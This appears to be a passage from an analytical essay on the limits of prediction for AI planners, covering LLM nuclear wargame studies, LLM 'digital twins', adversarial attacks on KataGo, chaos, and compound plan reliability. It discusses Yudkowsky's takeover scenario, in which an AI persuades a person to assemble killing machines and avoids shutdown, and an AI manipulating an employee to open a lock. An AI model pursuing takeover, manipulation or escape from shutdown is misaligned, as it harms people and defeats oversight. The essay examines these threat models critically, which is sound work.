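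The rules probably explain part of this, because a concession usually gave up territory and civilian deaths did not affect the score. The scenarios also included warnings that backing down would invite further challenges. But real leaders do make concessions under similar pressure. In 1962 Nikita Khrushchev withdrew Soviet missiles from Cuba, and John F. Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American ones from Turkey. A planner who rehearsed that crisis against opponents who never concede would have missed how it ended. Payne had no human players for comparison, and he argues that such simulations will be useful only once researchers have checked them against how people reason.

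Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) studied single decisions on a much larger scale in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. Specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, and the researchers put real countries into them and asked eight models each question five times. In the crisis scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 to 23% of their answers. Payne's much higher figure is consistent with this because his players had many chances to escalate. Even a 10% chance on each of 20 turns gives a 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88% chance of escalating at least once.

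All five answers agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions, so asking again may produce a different recommendation. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. That could be realistic or a stereotype, and there is no correct answer to check it against. Jensen and colleagues also cite research in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese. Real leaders can be inconsistent too, but there is no reason to think the language of a prompt affects a model the way fatigue or advice affects a president.

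### Simulated people checked against real answers

Researchers can check simulated people more directly with surveys, because the real people can answer the same questions. In the best-known project, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues simulated about 1,000 people individually. They gave a language model material from a two-hour interview with each person and had it answer a long social survey as that person.

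*Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (2026) reports that the simulations matched 72.8% of the people's answers, while the people themselves gave the same answers only 79.5% of the time when asked again two weeks later. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a score of about 0.92, where 1 means that the simulation matches a person as well as the person does two weeks later. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports a lower score of 0.86 for Park's project on the same kind of scale. Simulations that knew only facts such as age and sex scored 0.74, so the interviews added less than the 0.86 suggests. The score was only 0.66 for economic games, in which people make choices about money, and planners usually need to know what people will do more than what they will say in a survey.

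Other researchers have built "digital twins" from more than 500 survey answers per person. According to *Who are you?* (2026), the twins' answers had an average correlation of only 0.20 with the real people's across 164 outcomes, a modest improvement on a model that knew nothing about the individual. With a correlation of r, the best straight-line prediction still leaves this share of the typical error:

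√(1 − r²) = √(1 − 0.04) ≈ 0.98

A twin with a correlation of 0.20 would therefore reduce the error by about 2% compared with predicting the average for everyone.

Such a weak correlation can coexist with a high rate of matching answers. If 80% of people would say yes to a question, a model that always answers yes will be right 80% of the time but cannot identify who would say no. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found this problem in personality tests, where most models stayed close to what is typical of people in general. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) found that twins could reproduce the average results of experiments but gave little information about which individuals differed from the average. Newer models and fuller information about each person improved some scores but did not reliably reduce the number of real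 people researchers needed to survey.

Simulations of whole populations do better. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports a system that got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3% of the time, compared with about half for guessing. The test used surveys from the same families as the training data, so the system might do worse on an unfamiliar subject.

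An imitation may be convincing but inaccurate. *Individual Turing Test* (2026) used a decade of one volunteer's private messages to generate replies in that person's style. Five strangers found some of the simulated replies at least as convincing as the real ones, but seven people who knew the volunteer picked the real replies most often. The test was tiny, with one volunteer and twelve judges, but it suggests that planners should not trust a simulated general just because it sounds right to them.

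A government preparing a public announcement could use accurate group averages, but a commander facing one particular opponent needs to know how that person differs from the average. The simulations are weakest at predicting those differences. An enemy leader also has a strong motive to mislead, which the survey subjects mostly lacked.

### Go programs that lost to unusual play

A simulator of the board game Go is perfect because the rules fully define the game. The program KataGo became stronger than any human largely by playing millions of games against itself. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program purely to beat KataGo, and it went on to win more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

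The attacker otherwise played badly, and human amateurs could beat it. It let KataGo's stones form a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounded the ring. KataGo rated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked with the researchers, learned the method and in early 2023 won 14 of 15 games against a top program without a computer's help during play.

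KataGo's training had not exposed the weakness because its opponents were copies of itself, which had the same weakness. More self-play would have given KataGo little practice against an opponent who could exploit the ring.

By 2024 researchers had tested three defences: training the program on examples of the ring attack, training it over repeated rounds against new attackers, and using a different type of neural network. Some of these stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers still beat every version in most games, usually with another variation on the ring.

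The attackers could practise against an unchanging copy of the program, an advantage that real opponents seldom have. An enemy could not practise this way against an American admiral, but could against a publicly available AI model that the admiral's staff used to plan the operation. A human who lost to the ring once would also watch for it in the next game, but this does not help someone who gets only one game.

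### Chaos and the pinball

Even if a far better simulator had no such blind spots, chaos would limit what it could predict, because tiny differences grow exponentially in a chaotic system such as the weather. The physicist Jeffrey Heninger (2023) illustrates this with a simplified pinball machine, in which a ball bounces among three disks. Each disk has a radius R of 2 centimetres, and the disks are at least L = 5 centimetres apart.

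Suppose that the ball's path would miss the centre of a disk by a distance b. It then strikes the disk at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ. A small error in the path, db, changes that angle by dθ = db/(R cos θ). The ball's direction after the bounce is then wrong by twice as much, and the error grows as the ball travels to the next disk:

New error ≥ L × 2dθ = 2L × db/(R cos θ) ≥ (2L/R) × db = 5 × db

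The last step holds because cos θ is never more than 1. If the error starts at the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, then after 12 bounces it is at least:

5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ metres ≈ 0.024 metres, or 2.4 centimetres

That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next one. More intelligence would not help, because the rules are already known exactly. More precise measurement would help only a little. Someone who can measure to a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces, and measuring a million times more precisely adds only eight or nine. Quantum mechanics also limits precision, because the ball's speed becomes less certain as its position becomes more certain.

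Heninger and Johnson's *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023) applies the argument more widely. After about ten days, they write, a detailed simulation predicts the weather less accurately than historical averages for the same place. They accept that the averages can often be predicted. In January 1944, planners could work out how often early June brought calm seas to the Channel, though nobody could have known what it would be like on 6 June.

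AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) extends the argument to people. It argues that where a brain behaves chaotically, even the best physically possible copy would stop matching the original within about a second. This would rule out scenarios in which an AI sets off a long, exactly planned chain of events by saying something to one person. The argument is more speculative for ordinary behaviour, because nobody knows how far chaos in neurons affects decisions, and routines such as catching the same train every morning are predictable even if neurons behave chaotically.

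Critics answer that a planner can succeed without such predictions, just as people can build roofs without forecasting next month's storms. They add that humans have achieved a great deal despite chaos, and that a more capable planner could presumably achieve more. Both points are right, but Heninger and Johnson claim only that some skills have an upper limit. Heninger himself describes how professional pinball players avoid the chaotic part of the board by catching the ball on a flipper, then aiming it up a ramp that scores well and returns it to them.

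### Facts that left no trace

A sceptic of AI's predictive powers has suggested another test. An AI chats for a week with an employee of the company that made it, then gets one chance to guess a password the employee has set, using only the conversation. The password can have up to ten characters. Lower-case letters and digits allow 36¹⁰ ten-character passwords, or about 3.7 quadrillion. The AI could do much better than a random guess, because people prefer memorable passwords and the conversation would reveal the employee's language, age and interests.

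But suppose that the password is the name of the employee's first cat. A previous owner chose the name, and the employee never mentions it. Apart from hints about the country and decade, the conversation would be the same whatever the cat was called, so P(conversation | name) equals P(conversation). Bayes' rule then gives:

P(name | conversation) = P(conversation | name) × P(name) / P(conversation) = P(name)

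The best guess is therefore the most common name for a cat. If one cat in 50 has that name, the AI has a 2% chance of being right, and a superintelligence could not do better. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that an AI may find new answers in old data, but it can do so only if the answer affected the data.

A capable AI could do more than guess the password. It could ask about the cat or look for old family photographs, but these add new observations, so they don't show that thinking alone would be enough. It could also persuade the employee to open the lock, which would avoid the need for the password but require predicting how the employee would respond.

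### Opponents who randomise or react

As matching pennies showed, a player who knows an opponent's strategy perfectly may still win only half the time if the opponent picks heads or tails at random with equal probability. An adversary can deliberately randomize in this way. If a navy chooses its patrol routes by rolling dice on the day, even a perfect simulator can give a smuggler only the odds of each route. The smuggler could respond by waiting to see which way the patrol goes, or by finding a crossing that no patrol covers.

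Opponents who react cause a different problem, because acting on a prediction may change their behaviour. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2's restraint encouraged its opponents to take risks, which then put it in positions where it stopped holding back. Someone who had watched it play under other deadlines might have predicted this. Researchers can repeat such tests on an AI model as often as they like, but they cannot put a foreign president through the same crisis a hundred times. The practical response is to limit the opponent's options, so that predicting its choice matters less.

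### Which replies work for a single move

Planners sometimes have to take on unpredictable tasks, which Yudkowsky says good engineers refuse. The Normandy planners could choose a beach, but any landing in France would depend on the weather and the German response.

Gathering information first still works for facts that exist before the move. The Allies chose possible dates for the invasion from the tides and moonlight, which are predictable years ahead, and left the final decision until they had a forecast for the next day or two. Eisenhower then postponed the landings from 5 to 6 June because of bad weather. He could not observe the German response before deciding, because it did not exist until the troops landed. Gathering information can also reveal the plan. If German sentries had caught the two commandos drilling samples from the sand, they might have guessed why the men were there.

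Hedging works if people prepare the alternatives and can tell in time which one they need. The larger helicopters waiting near Abbottabad were useful no matter what brought the first helicopter down, but a hedge against one specific failure doesn't help with a different one. Each hedge also uses resources and may make the operation harder to hide.

A move can be corrected along the way only if it lasts long enough. A bomb's chain reaction is over in about a millionth of a second, but Curiosity had about seven minutes to steer. In the pinball example, regular corrections would keep the error small. Suppose a player could measure the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre and re-aim it just as precisely after every second bounce. If the error grew fivefold with each bounce, it would reach 0.1 × 5² = 2.5 millimetres before each correction, however long the game lasted. Without corrections,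 it would exceed the radius of a disk by the fourth bounce.

To correct an error, people still have to see it in time and have a way to reverse it. AI Impacts notes that anyone trying to control the weather would have to adjust their inputs daily. A government that cooled the climate could measure the global temperature, but might not know for decades how it had affected a particular city. An army that has landed can change its tactics, but cannot regain the advantage of surprise.

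A more capable planner could probably use all these methods better than people do. Its advantage would be greatest in slow tasks it chose itself, where it had no opponent and errors showed early, and much smaller in an instantaneous action against someone hiding the decisive fact.

### Five steps at 90%

Many plans work only if several steps succeed in turn. If each of five steps has a 90% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have, the whole plan has about a 59% chance (0.9⁵). For the whole plan to have a 90% chance, each step would need about a 98% chance.

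| Five-step plan | Chance that it succeeds |
|---|---|
| Each step works 90% of the time | 59% |
| The planner believes 90%, but the true figure is 80% | 33% |
| Each step works 90% of the time and allows one independent retry | 95% |
| The same, but the last step allows no retry | 86% |

The last row shows why it helps to have as few unrepeatable steps in a plan as possible. Apollo's planners did this by testing nearly everything except the powered descent on earlier flights. The second row shows how quickly modest overconfidence adds up, much as a simulator's small errors do for a robot.

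In *AGI Ruin* Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligence that persuades someone to mix proteins ordered by email. The proteins build a tiny factory, which builds more advanced machines that spread around the world and kill everyone at once. A sceptic divided this plan into five steps and estimated a chance of over 99% that at least one of them could not be calculated in practice. The sceptic acknowledges that this figure is a guess, and even if one detailed plan is unlikely to work, the chance that some plan would work could still be high. An AI with three independent plans, each with a 59% chance, would have a 1 − 0.41³ ≈ 93% chance that at least one succeeded. But this assumes the AI could try the next plan after a failure, which it could not do if the first failure exposed it and people shut it down.

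Current AI models are much better at getting an answer right once than at getting it right every time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions were arranged in groups of four close variants. The five best models scored 96 to 98% on a single try and 100% when one success in several tries was enough. They averaged 85.8% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and all the variants in a group. Among all 18 models, the gap between these last two measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

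Only someone who can try again and recognise the right answer can achieve the 100%, so the other figures matter more for a single action. If each step has a 97% chance of being right and mistakes are unrelated, a 20-step plan has a 54% chance of containing no mistakes. In this test the mistakes were often related, since 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped far less than with text. A planner who knew this could have people check everything that depended on an image.

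The scores probably understate how reliable the models are on ordinary easy tasks, because the researchers built the exam from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. The exam was also easier than a real operation, because the models faced one question at a time and nothing changed in the meantime. Kelly and colleagues contrast these failures with AI's recent successes in mathematics, where a proof checker can reject any number of failed attempts before anyone relies on the result. No equivalent checker exists for most single actions.
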